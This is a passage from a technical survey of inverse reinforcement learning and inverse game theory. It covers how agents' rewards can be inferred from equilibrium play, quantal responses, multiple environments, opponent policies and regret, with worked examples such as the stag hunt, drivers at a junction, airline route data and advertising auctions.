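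Such errors can make agents trained on the inferred rewards perform badly. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a Markov game in which two agents each choose one of two options. If their choices match, each earns 1 at every later step. Otherwise, each earns nothing. An observer who sees only one equilibrium can infer rewards under which mismatching is also an equilibrium. Agents that learn to mismatch each lose roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. If they are equally likely to settle on each of the inferred game's three equilibria, they mismatch with probability 2/3. This is a worst case because the proof uses a bad reward function from the feasible set. A better selection rule might avoid the problem.

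Freihaut and Ramponi also define a stricter feasible set, which contains only rewards consistent with every equilibrium of the true game. An observer would rarely see all of those equilibria or be able to compute them. For future work, they suggest choosing rewards that make the observed equilibrium the only one. That would prevent the mismatches, but it would give the wrong answer in the stag hunt, because both players hunting hare is also an equilibrium of the true game.

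### What mistakes reveal

Hunters who make mistakes give the observer more to go on, because each of them sometimes faces a partner who hunts hare. Suppose the observer knows that both hunters have the same payoffs, but not what they are. Call a hunter's payoff $A$ if both hunt stag, $B$ for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, $C$ for hunting stag while the partner hunts hare, and $D$ if both hunt hare. If a hunter with precision $\beta$ chooses stag with probability $p$, and the partner does so with probability $q$, QRE implies

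$$q\,(B-A) + (1-q)(D-C) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the earlier example, the hunter with precision 0.5 chose stag 78% of the time and the hunter with precision 1 chose it 89% of the time. These frequencies give one equation for each hunter:

$$0.89\,(B-A) + 0.11\,(D-C) = -2.53$$

$$0.78\,(B-A) + 0.22\,(D-C) = -2.09$$

The solution is $B-A = -2.97$ and $D-C = 1.03$. The true values are −3 and 1, and the discrepancy comes from rounding the frequencies. Since $B-A$ is negative, the underlying game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players hunt stag. Since $D-C$ is positive, it also has one in which both hunt hare. Neither of the two misleading tables fits. In simulations of simple games, Freihaut and Ramponi similarly found that rewards inferred from QRE play created no new pure-strategy equilibria and correlated more closely with the true rewards than those inferred from Nash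 play.

However, the equations determine only the differences between payoffs. The true values of $C$ and $D$ are 0 and 1. If they were 5 and 6, the hunters would behave in exactly the same way, but each would earn 6 when both hunted hare and only 3 when both hunted stag, and each would always prefer the other to hunt hare. In the true game, a stag hunter is better off with a partner who hunts stag. A machine that chooses its own prey to help a hunter needs to know which game the hunters are playing, and it can't learn this from their choices.

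The calculation also requires the hunters to have the same payoffs. Otherwise, there would be four unknown payoff differences and only two equations. The hunters' precisions also have to differ, since otherwise both would choose stag equally often and the two equations would be identical.

The observer must also know both hunters' precisions. Only the product of precision and payoff difference affects choices, so doubling both precisions and halving every payoff leaves the choices unchanged. An observer who misjudges both precisions by the same factor therefore gets only the scale of the payoffs wrong. Misjudging one hunter's precision relative to the other's is worse. An observer who assumes that both precisions are 1 will infer from the same frequencies that $B-A$ is about −0.4 and $D-C$ is about −7.9. Both are negative, so the observer will conclude that stag is dominant.

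The equations hold whether or not the QRE is unique. This helps because the conditions for uniqueness are not fully understood, as *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) notes. But the hunters have to choose both actions often enough for the observer to use the equations. When both hunters have a precision of 5 and have settled on stag, each chooses hare about once in three million rounds, so the observer can infer little more than if the hunters made no errors.

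### When one player's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, both players' choices are evidence about the same payoffs. Suppose the first player's payoff is also a sum of one term for each player's action, $R(a,b) = f(a) + g(b)$. The term $g(b)$ doesn't affect which action the first player prefers, so with a known precision her choices fix $f$ up to a constant. The second player receives $-f(a)-g(b)$, so his choices fix $g$ in the same way. In a one-shot game, the two players' choices together identify $R$ up to a constant. If the game weren't zero-sum, neither player's choices would depend on $g$, and it would stay hidden, like the hunters' preferences about each other's prey.

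In a Markov game, shaping remains possible even when rewards split, so Freihaut and Ramponi's results for such rewards require data from two environments. Assuming that rewards split also removes much of what makes an interaction strategic, because in a one-shot game each player's best action is then the same whatever the other does. Such rewards can't describe the two drivers, because a collision happens only if both go, and its penalty therefore isn't the sum of a penalty for her going and a penalty for him going.

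In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study zero-sum games without requiring payoffs to split. If one player has $m$ actions and the other has $n$, their choice probabilities in a QRE give $m+n-2$ equations for $mn$ payoffs. With ten actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, which leaves only the $d$ weights to infer. They prove that the weights are identifiable if and only if the equations include $d$ independent ones.

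Even with more equations than weights, behaviour may not determine the weights. Suppose a footballer taking a penalty scores exactly when the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, and the only unknown is how much a goal is worth. There are two equations and one weight, but both players choose each side half the time whatever a goal is worth, so both equations reduce to $0 = 0$. If everyone knows that shots to the left sometimes miss, the players depart from an even split by an amount that depends on the value of a goal.

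When the weights are identifiable, Liao and colleagues estimate how often each player takes each action, then find the weights that best fit the equations. Halving the typical error in the payoffs takes four times as many recorded rounds. When the weights aren't identifiable, the method returns every set of weights, up to a size limit, that fits the equations within the sampling error. With more data, this collection converges to the feasible set. The method requires the players' precision as an input. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) addresses the harder problem of inferring payoffs and precision together.

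### How much data it takes

So far the observer has known the players' choice probabilities exactly. With a finite record, small errors in these probabilities can greatly change the inferred rewards. After about 400 rounds of the stag hunt, the first hunter's recorded frequency will typically be off by about 2 percentage points. If the record shows 80% instead of 78%, the two equations give a $D-C$ of about 4 instead of 1.

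For two agents in a Markov game playing a QRE, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}_1|\,|\mathcal{A}_2|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon$ is the most an agent could still gain when everyone follows an equilibrium of the inferred game, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest action. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many samples. Doubling the agents' planning horizon, which is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, requires about 16 times as many. Halving $\Delta_{\min}$ also requires about 16 times as many, because the equations for the reward use the logarithm of one agent's choice probability and divide by the other's.

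The numerator includes the number of joint actions because the observer has to estimate the probabilities of the next states separately for each one. Two drivers with five actions each have 25 joint actions, while six such drivers have 15,625. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the number of agents. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that computing an equilibrium from known rewards is similarly demanding in the worst case. They also assume that the observer can try any joint action in any state and observe the result, which nobody can do with real traffic. The bound gives a sufficient amount of data, but less might be enough.

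Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, find the minimum amount of data needed to estimate the feasible set in one-shot games between two players with $n$ actions each. They first show that, without further assumptions, no fixed amount of data guarantees a good estimate. Suppose a hunter's partner always hunts stag. If the hunter never hunts hare, hare can be worth anything up to the value of stag. But if the hunter chooses hare once in a billion rounds, an exact Nash equilibrium requires the two to be worth the same. No one could tell these hunters apart from a realistic record of their play, yet their feasible sets are very different.

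Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that players take each action either never or with at least some minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true set, with payoffs between −1 and 1 and a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, the observer then needs a number of rounds of the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\bigl(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\bigr)} + \frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

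The left-hand term is the amount of data needed to see every action that the players use, and the right-hand term is the amount needed to estimate how often they use each one. The amount of data needed grows with $n$ rather than with the number of joint actions, because a one-shot game has no transitions to learn.

Another version of the problem allows players to fall short of their best response by up to $\alpha$. The observer then no longer needs a minimum probability, but the requirement becomes $(n+\log(1/\delta))/(\varepsilon^2\alpha)$. With ten actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the term $n/\varepsilon^2$ is 1,000, and dividing by an $\alpha$ of 0.05 raises it to 20,000. No method can do substantially better in the worst case, at least when $\varepsilon$ is small. A simple method achieves these rates by recording how often each player takes each action, then returning every payoff table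 for which those frequencies are an exact or approximate equilibrium.

Even a perfect estimate of this set leaves the observer with many payoff tables. Barbara and colleagues argue for keeping the whole set and narrowing it later with whatever else the user knows, for instance that the game is symmetric. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, instead returns one representative reward function for each agent, with no claim that it is the true one. The test is whether the rewards make the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, given what each agent expects the others to do.

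## Which extra observations narrow the rewards down

An observer can rule out more of the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour only by seeing the same person act under different conditions. It helps to vary how actions affect the world and how the other agents play. Liu and Lin prove that an observer who assumes nothing about the form of the payoffs needs both kinds of variation.

### Changing how the world responds

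Potential shaping stays hidden because its gains and losses cancel over time, and whether they cancel depends on what each action leads to. For example, the pharmacist's altered rewards gave her 90 more for opening a shop and 10 less for each later year she chose to keep it open. The gain and the losses cancel in her own town, where a shop stays open until she closes it.

Suppose we also observe her in a town where landlords end half of all leases each year. If she opens once and stays as long as she can, the yearly losses now have a present value of only about 16. The altered rewards therefore make opening worth about 74 more than her true rewards do. If she is no keener to open than her true rewards imply, we can rule the altered ones out. (This works only if rewards depend on the current state and what she does in it. If they could also depend on the next state, shaping would cancel in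 every town.)

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that observing a single noisy chooser in two sufficiently different environments, or in some cases under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this that uses only the transition probabilities and discount factors, so a researcher can run it before recording anyone. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the only shaping change the two environments share is adding a constant.

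### Changing how the others play

New opponents can't expose shaping, and a new environment can't separate payoffs that an opponent's habits have blended together.

Suppose a baker and her rival each decide every week whether to advertise. Their street is either quiet or busy, and advertising affects which it will be next week. The baker therefore has eight unknown payoffs. Now add the following amounts to them, whether or not she advertises herself:

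| | Rival doesn't advertise | Rival advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | −1 | 4 |
| Busy week | −4 | 6 |

If the rival advertises in 20% of quiet weeks and 40% of busy ones, the addition averages 0 in both. If he advertises in 60% of quiet weeks and 60% of busy ones, it averages 2 in both. Under either policy, the baker can't affect how much she gets from the addition, however advertising affects the street, so her behaviour stays the same. But if he advertises in half of each, the addition averages 1.5 in quiet weeks and 1 in busy ones, which gives her a reason to keep the street quiet.

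Counting such additions shows how many rival policies an observer needs. With $M$ states and $B$ combinations of rival actions, an addition of this kind has $MB$ values. To stay hidden under one rival policy, it must have the same average in all $M$ states, which imposes $M-1$ conditions. After $E$ policies, at least $MB - E(M-1)$ independent additions are still hidden. Only the constant should remain, so the observer needs

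$$E \ge \left\lceil \frac{MB-1}{M-1} \right\rceil.$$

Liu and Lin prove that this many well-chosen policies are also enough, given two suitable environments, a known discount factor and a known distribution of errors. For the baker, the formula gives three. Her choices against each policy provide two equations:

| Rival policies | Environments | Equations | Independent equations | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
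| 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | A constant and a shaping change |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | At most 6 | At least a constant and a shaping change |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | At most 6 | At least a constant and an addition like the one above |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 7 | A constant |

With seven independent equations for eight payoffs, the observer can even learn whether the baker benefits when her rival advertises. In the one-shot stag hunt, the observer could not tell from a hunter's choices which prey they wanted their partner to hunt. The observer can learn this kind of preference from the baker's choices because they affect how busy the street is next week, and her rival acts differently in quiet and busy weeks.

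The number of policies the observer needs grows quickly with the number of rivals. Five rivals with two actions each have 32 joint actions, so the observer needs at least 33 policies. If the rivals' effects add together, seven policies are enough when there are at least six states. This assumption also rules out most shaping changes, so a single environment can be enough, though using only one may require more policies.

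### Identified but barely measured

Under these counts, any difference between policies is enough, however small. A rival's advertising 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time would count as three different policies, but to learn from them the observer would have to detect how the baker responds to a change of a tenth of a percentage point.

Liu and Lin prove that the weakest evidence about the payoffs shrinks at least in proportion to the spread of the rivals' policies. If the policies are ten times closer together, the observer needs about 100 times as much data. When a payoff depends on what two rivals do jointly, the observer needs about 10,000 times as much, because the joint effect shows up only when both rivals change their policies. Adding environments doesn't remove this limit. In a simulation with 2,000 markets and one rival, reducing the spread from 0.4 to 0.02 widened the interval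 for a payoff that depended on the rival from 0.30 to 8.77. The interval for a payoff that didn't depend on the rival stayed at about 0.11.

The same problem arises with one agent and two similar environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which an agent earns 1 in one of two states and nothing in the other. The agent's actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and very little in the second. The reward is identifiable by Rolland and colleagues' test. Yet a reward with the opposite sign fits the agent's behaviour almost perfectly, because the agent has almost no way to act on its preference. In a third environment, where actions do control the state, an agent trained on this opposite reward leaves the rewarded state whenever it can.

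Liu and Lin tested how much they could infer from real data on American Airlines' decisions to serve 241 US routes between 2016 and 2019, with Southwest as the rival. They divided the data into six groups by period and route length, hoping that Southwest's policy would vary between them. But Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, so the data contained little evidence of what American does when Southwest is absent.

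The equations determined 42 of 48 independent combinations of payoffs, including some that depend on Southwest. Liu and Lin measured payoffs in logit units, each of which multiplies the odds of serving a route by about 2.7. American's observed behaviour spanned 8.9 units, but even the best-measured contrast that depends on Southwest had a 95% interval 52.7 units wide. Narrowing that interval to 8.9 units would take roughly $(52.7/8.9)^2 \approx 35$ times as much information. The data were also consistent with American's payoffs not depending on Southwest at all.

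Even this may be too optimistic. Jet fuel cost 36% more in the later period, so American's payoffs had probably changed, but the method assumes they stay the same. The groups also contained different mixes of routes, which can make Southwest's policy appear to vary when it doesn't. Liu and Lin tried five ways of dividing the data, and in three of them Southwest's behaviour varied no more between groups than chance would produce. A researcher can test for this variation before inferring any payoffs.

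### One player at a time

*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for inferring rewards from a record of a single equilibrium. The method first estimates each player's policy by copying the recorded actions. Then, for each player in turn, it fixes the other players' policies at their estimates and runs single-agent IRL. It does not need to compute an equilibrium of the whole game, and it still works when the game has several equilibria.

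Fu and colleagues prove that if the single-agent step works well, the recorded behaviour is an approximate equilibrium under the inferred rewards. In one-shot games, the policies learned from those rewards also form an approximate equilibrium under the true rewards, with an error proportional to the number of players. The proof doesn't extend to Markov games in general, because players affect one another's future states. Mistakes in copying the policies add more error, which grows with the number of players and roughly quadruples when the planning horizon doubles.

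One test of the method used a simulated game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark and another pushes it away. Regret, the most either player could have gained by changing its policy, averaged 0.067 with the method, compared with 0.011 for the original players and 41.3 for random ones. Directly copying the original players' actions, without inferring a reward, gave a lower regret of 0.032, so good play against the same opponent is weak evidence that an inferred reward is right.

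In the game of chicken, a reward inferred from play against one opponent can fail against another. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. Fu and colleagues used a record in which the first driver always swerved and the second always went straight. The inferred reward gave the first driver 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the other driver did. This reproduces the record perfectly, but if she followed it against someone who always swerved, she would still swerve and get a true payoff of 0 instead of the 1 she would get by going straight. An observer who saw our earlier driver only against the pushy driver would make the same mistake.

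Fu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, which they call player-agnostic rationality. The most a player could earn under the inferred reward should be close to the most they could earn under the true reward, whatever policies the other players use. As written, this standard is not quite strict enough, because a reward that swapped the values of two actions could meet it and still make the wrong action look best. They suggest meeting the standard by either observing the same player with different opponents or assuming more about the form of the reward, and they test the second approach on auctions.

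In an auction, the rules determine everything about the payoffs except how much each bidder values the item. The winner gets that value minus the price, and the losers get nothing. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, people bid less than that, but in equilibrium a higher value still leads to a higher bid. For example, if two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, each bids half their value, so a bid of 30 implies a value of 60. Under mild assumptions, bids also identify values in the generalized second-price auctions that search engines use to sell advertising slots.

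In simulations with four bidders, the method recovered their average values fairly accurately in all three types of auction. Fu and colleagues then lowered the average values of one bidder's three rivals by 1 in a first-price auction, and compared how much that bidder earned with different strategies:

| Strategy | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium bidding with the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
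| Bidding with the inferred value | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Bidding with an inferred neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copying the original bids | 0.208 | 0.386 |

The bidder with the inferred value adapted almost perfectly. The neural network could represent many more reward functions, and the reward it learned did no better than copying once the rivals changed. But inferring the value worked only because the researchers already knew the rest of the payoff. With real bidders, that knowledge would be wrong if a bidder also cared about keeping the item from a rival.

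### Collecting data on people

Researchers should try to observe each person in more than one environment and with opponents who behave very differently from one another. They should also record who the opponents were and what the person knew about them. A driver who meets a pushy stranger may expect him to drive like an average person, and her response then reveals little about how she would act if she knew he was pushy. Equilibrium models don't allow for this, because they assume that people correctly anticipate how their opponents will behave.

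In a laboratory, researchers can choose the environments in which they observe an agent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an experimenter who can present any environment needs only a few to remove the ambiguity that experiments can remove. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the experimenter chooses from a fixed list. The method tries each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal the most. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods, but it covers only a single agent, and the paper's examples are robotics labs and driving simulators, where the environment is easy to change.

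Researchers can vary the opponents by having people play against a programmed partner or, as Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest, by observing the same individuals in different groups. They can also pay people to act differently. If going is worth 2 more to a driver than yielding, a payment of 2 for yielding makes her indifferent, so researchers can measure the difference by finding that payment. But raising the payment until she switches can give a wrong estimate, because people who learn from experience also respond to earlier payments.

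Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, solve this by continually adjusting the payments to make the player's favoured actions less attractive. Over many rounds, the average payments offset the differences in value between actions. They also send players signals, which lets them study one player at a time. The method can't reveal how much a player benefits from what others do, since the players' one-shot game is the same in every round. The proof covers agents that learn to do about as well as the best fixed action would have, which people may not manage. These agents also don't see the payments before they choose, and people would have to consent to that.

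Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does, observing behaviour in any number of environments can't fully determine the reward. A person may be much happier on sunny days, but if nothing she does affects the weather, we can't learn this from her choices. We can predict her actions without knowing it, but we need it to judge how well off she is.

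Some informative experiments would be unethical. For example, the most informative way to learn how much drivers dislike collisions would be to expose them to reckless drivers on real roads. A simulator can do this safely, but people may care less about avoiding a simulated crash because it hurts nobody. Researchers can instead study changes that happen anyway, such as a new traffic law or a redesigned junction. They have to check that the same people are still using the road and that the change hasn't altered what those people value.

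## Fitting rewards by requiring that nobody could have done much better

One family of methods fits rewards to a record of people's behaviour by searching for rewards under which every agent's regret is small, meaning that nobody could have gained much by acting differently. Most of these methods don't need to compute an equilibrium.

### A hundred encounters

Suppose two drivers with the payoffs from earlier (−10 for a collision, 2 for going while the other yields and 0 for yielding) meet 100 times. Each driver goes while the other yields in 45 meetings. Both yield in the other 10, and they never both go.

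This pattern is a correlated equilibrium if neither driver could gain by consistently replacing one action with the other. The first driver went 45 times and earned 2 each time, when yielding would have earned her nothing:

$$45\,(2-0) = 90 \ge 0.$$

She yielded 55 times. Going instead would have caused 45 collisions and got her through first 10 times:

$$45\,\bigl(0-(-10)\bigr) + 10\,(0-2) = 430 \ge 0.$$

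The second driver's inequalities are the same, so neither driver has any regret.

The drivers could not plausibly have produced this record by choosing independently. Each driver went in 45% of the meetings, so independent choices would have led to about 20 collisions, and the chance of having none is less than one in a billion. But a traffic signal could easily produce this record by showing each driver green in a different 45% of the meetings and showing both red in the remaining 10%.

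Now suppose the observer doesn't know that going first is worth 2 and a collision −10, and calls these payoffs $g$ and $-c$. The inequalities become $45g \ge 0$ and $45c \ge 10g$, so $c$ is at least $2g/9$. The true value of $5g$ satisfies this, but so does $500g$, because the drivers never collide and their behaviour sets no upper limit on $c$. An observer who assumed a Nash equilibrium would get a single, wrong value of about $1.2g$. If the drivers randomised independently and used both actions, each would have to be indifferent between the two, so $0.45c = 0.55g$, but the drivers are actually following the signal.

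### Predicting behaviour without choosing a reward

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, use regret to predict behaviour. They describe each outcome by features, such as whether there was a collision, and assume that payoffs are a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. They require the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the recorded behaviour for every possible set of weights. Because this includes the true weights, the predicted behaviour is at least as rational as the recorded behaviour.

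For the two drivers, this requirement is quite restrictive. If they cared only about avoiding collisions, the record would show no regret, but a prediction with any collisions in it would, because a driver could have avoided them by yielding. The prediction therefore can't contain collisions. Setting $c$ to $2g/9$ also limits the prediction to at most two meetings in which both yield for every nine in which the second driver goes alone.

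Many patterns can still satisfy the requirement. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, so that the prediction adds as little as possible to what the evidence supports. At the same junction, this reproduces the recorded split of 45, 45 and 10. The method is more useful in a new situation with the same features but different outcomes or players.

Waugh and colleagues (2013) tested an extended version of the method on a simulated routing game, on records of people deciding whether to enter a market, and on hotel chains in Texas. The 2011 paper also presented the method as a way to recover a reward function, whereas the 2013 paper claims only that it can predict and generalise behaviour. The narrower claim is safer because a prediction that has to work for every set of weights can be accurate without identifying the right ones.

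### How hard the computation is

The correlated-equilibrium inequalities are linear in the payoffs, so linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can find payoffs that satisfy them. The difficulty is the number of payoffs. If 20 drivers each choose between two roads, there are more than a million joint actions, and each driver could have a different payoff for every one.

But if a driver cares only about how many others are on the same road, 40 numbers are enough to give the delay on each road for each possible number of users. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) prove that for most of the games that researchers describe compactly in this way, an algorithm can find payoffs consistent with an observed correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. That is, the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The result also requires a compact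 description of the observed equilibrium, for example as a mixture of a few patterns in which drivers choose independently. Observations from days when different roads are closed add more inequalities to the same program.

This makes explaining a Nash equilibrium easier than finding one, because the observer already has the equilibrium and only has to work out which payoffs would make it one.

The problem becomes much harder if the observer doesn't know who affects whom. Suppose there are 30 games, and the observer has three candidate networks of who affects whom in each. Each combination of networks is easy to check, but there are about 200 trillion combinations. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that inferring the network and the payoffs together is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. They show that a fast algorithm for this problem would also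 solve 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem. Some cases may still be easy, but in general researchers need to know who affects whom before they try to infer what people value.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers also require each player's payoff parameters to add up to 1, to exclude trivial answers such as payoffs of zero. In some games, equal payoffs for every outcome are still allowed. The program can also favour certain payoffs, such as those with few non-zero entries, but then the answer depends partly on that preference.

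*Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (2025) instead selects the incenter of the feasible set, which is roughly the point farthest from its boundaries, so small errors in the data are less likely to rule out the chosen payoffs. For the two drivers, with $g$ and $c$ measured on the same scale, the incenter is at about $c = 1.25g$. This is far from the true $5g$, because the true payoffs are no more likely to be in the middle of the feasible set than elsewhere in it.

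### Minimising the gain from deviating

Real records often violate the inequalities slightly, and then no useful payoffs satisfy them all. The observer can minimise the violation instead. This leads to a min–max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{x_1',\dots,x_P'}\; \sum_{i=1}^{P}\bigl[U_i(x_i', \hat{x}_{-i};\theta) - U_i(\hat{x};\theta)\bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown payoff parameters, $\hat{x}$ is what the $P$ players did, and $x_i'$ is an alternative for player $i$. For a given $\theta$, the inner part finds each player's best alternative, holding the other players' actions at $\hat{x}$. The outer part searches for the $\theta$ that makes these alternatives least attractive. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, credit Goktas and colleagues with polynomial-time algorithms for min–max versions of the problem. These algorithms assume access to an oracle, a routine that answers queries about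 the game.

Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, average this total gain over all observations and call it the suboptimality loss. They assume utilities are weighted sums of known features. This makes the loss convex in the weights, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. At each step, the algorithm computes every player's best response to the others' recorded actions, so it never has to solve for an equilibrium. It then compares the features of these responses with those of the actual choices and adjusts the weights to shrink the gain.

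The main alternative uses first-order conditions. If a firm has chosen its output well and is not at a capacity limit, producing slightly more or less won't raise its profit, so the slope of its profit at that output is zero. Methods based on inverse variational inequalities choose parameters that bring these slopes as close to zero as possible. But with noisy data, they can do this by making the whole profit function nearly flat. Every output then looks almost optimal, and the fitted model is of little use for predicting what the firm will do next.

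Feik and colleagues compared the first-order method with the suboptimality loss on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms sold to seven markets. Each method had 20 observations per game, with varying amounts of noise added to the firms' equilibrium outputs, and had to predict outputs under new demand conditions. Without noise, both predicted almost perfectly. Once the noise passed about 5% of the outputs' size, the first-order method's errors rose sharply, while those of the suboptimality loss grew slowly. With high noise, extra data made the first-order method worse. The firms were all playing an equilibrium before the noise was added, so the experiment tests how the methods handle errors in measurement more than errors in reasoning.

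The advantage depends on the shape of the utilities. If each player's utility is a straight line in its own action, the two losses are identical. Otherwise, Feik and colleagues prove that

$$\left(\mu - \tfrac{L}{2}\right)\ell_{\text{pred}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{sub}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{VI}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{sub}}$ is the suboptimality loss, $\ell_{\text{VI}}$ is the first-order loss, and $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the squared distance from the observed actions to the equilibrium that the model predicts. The number $\mu$ measures how strongly the game pushes players towards a single equilibrium, and $L$ limits how sharply each player's utility curves. If $\mu$ is greater than $L/2$, driving the suboptimality loss to zero also drives the prediction error to zero. If it isn't, the bound guarantees nothing. Even perfect predictions can come from the wrong parameters, as Feik and colleagues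 point out.

The loss would also work badly on our 100 encounters if we treated each one as a separate observation. In the 10 encounters where both drivers yielded, each could have gained $g$ by going, and in the other 90 nobody could have gained anything, so the average loss per encounter is $0.2g$. If $g$ and $c$ must be non-negative and sum to 1, the loss is smallest when $g$ is zero, as if the drivers got nothing from going first. This mistake comes from comparing each choice with what the other driver happened to do that time, which she couldn't have known. The correlated-equilibrium inequalities instead compare averages over all the encounters in which she made the same choice.

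### People who are still learning

Advertisers bid for space on search pages in auctions that run every time someone searches, against rivals who keep changing their bids. They may never reach an equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, therefore assume only that an advertiser does nearly as well over time as they would have done with the best single bid. If $b^t$ is the list of bids in auction $t$ and $v_i$ is what a click is worth to advertiser $i$, this means that

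$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U_i(b^t; v_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U_i(b', b_{-i}^t; v_i) - \varepsilon_i$$

for every fixed bid $b'$. Many simple learning algorithms eventually achieve a small $\varepsilon_i$, and the observer doesn't need to know which one the advertiser uses. Nor does the advertiser need correct beliefs about what rivals will do.

The observer usually doesn't know $\varepsilon_i$ either, so Nekipelov and colleagues look for all pairs of a value and a regret consistent with the bids, and call these pairs the rationalizable set. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that each alternative bid gives one linear inequality, because the data determine how many clicks that bid would have added or lost and how much it would have cost.

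Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 4 more clicks a day for 8 more euros, and a lower bid would have lost 2 clicks and saved 7 euros. If a click is worth $v$ euros, the daily regret must be at least $4v-8$ and at least $7-2v$. No value of $v$ makes both bounds zero or less, so the advertiser can't have bid perfectly. The smallest possible regret is 2 euros, at a value of 2.50 euros per click. If we allow a regret of up to 3 euros, the value can be anything from 2 to 2.75 euros. Researchers who need a single estimate often use the value with the smallest regret, which assumes that the advertiser made as few mistakes as possible.

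In data from Microsoft's search auctions, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers typically bid well below their estimated value, commonly by as much as 40%. Each advertiser's estimated regret was tiny for some listings but well above zero for most, which suggests that the advertiser was still learning. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) later applied rationalizable sets to advertisers who often changed their bids in six advertising markets. It also points out that the set's shape depends on how a bidder learns, so it may contain evidence about the learning algorithm as well as the value. But the estimates could not be checked, because no outsider knew what a click was really worth to the advertisers.

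Nisan and Noti (2016) provided that check in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*. They put 120 people into groups of five and had each group compete in 1,500 simulated advertising auctions over 25 minutes. Each person received a random value per click, between 21 and 45 coins. The players changed their bids throughout, and more often as time went on, even in auctions where the best strategy was to bid one's value. Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value by choosing the one with the smallest regret over the second half of the session.

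The estimates were at least as accurate as those from methods that assume equilibrium, but every method made large errors for players with low values. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. The gap was smaller in coins, since low-value players had less to win. Low-value players overbid significantly, perhaps out of frustration at repeatedly getting the worst advertising slots when they bid sensibly. An observer who assumes low regret will therefore tend to overestimate their values.

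Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so low-value players played worse because of their position in the game, not because they were worse at auctions to begin with. This is a problem for regret-based inference, because its errors fall mostly on people at a disadvantage instead of averaging out.

### Using the learning itself as evidence

A low-regret assumption doesn't constrain the order in which people acted, although how someone reacts to a new experience can reveal a lot about their payoffs. Suppose a driver keeps a score for each action, starting at zero. After each meeting, she moves each score halfway towards what that action would have earned, then chooses with a precision of 1. If the other driver has just yielded, her score for going rises to 1, and she goes 73% of the time at the next meeting. If he has just gone, her score for going falls to −5, and she goes less than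 1% of the time. An observer who knows her learning rule can work out both payoffs for going from these two reactions, even if she only meets one other driver.

An and Du's method, DIML, uses this idea to infer a shared payoff rule, such as the secret formula an online platform uses to pay its workers. It starts with a guess at the rule, usually a neural network, and calculates what each agent would have earned from every action it could have taken. It puts these amounts into a model of learning like the driver's, which gives a probability for each agent's next action. It then adjusts the guess to make the recorded actions more likely.

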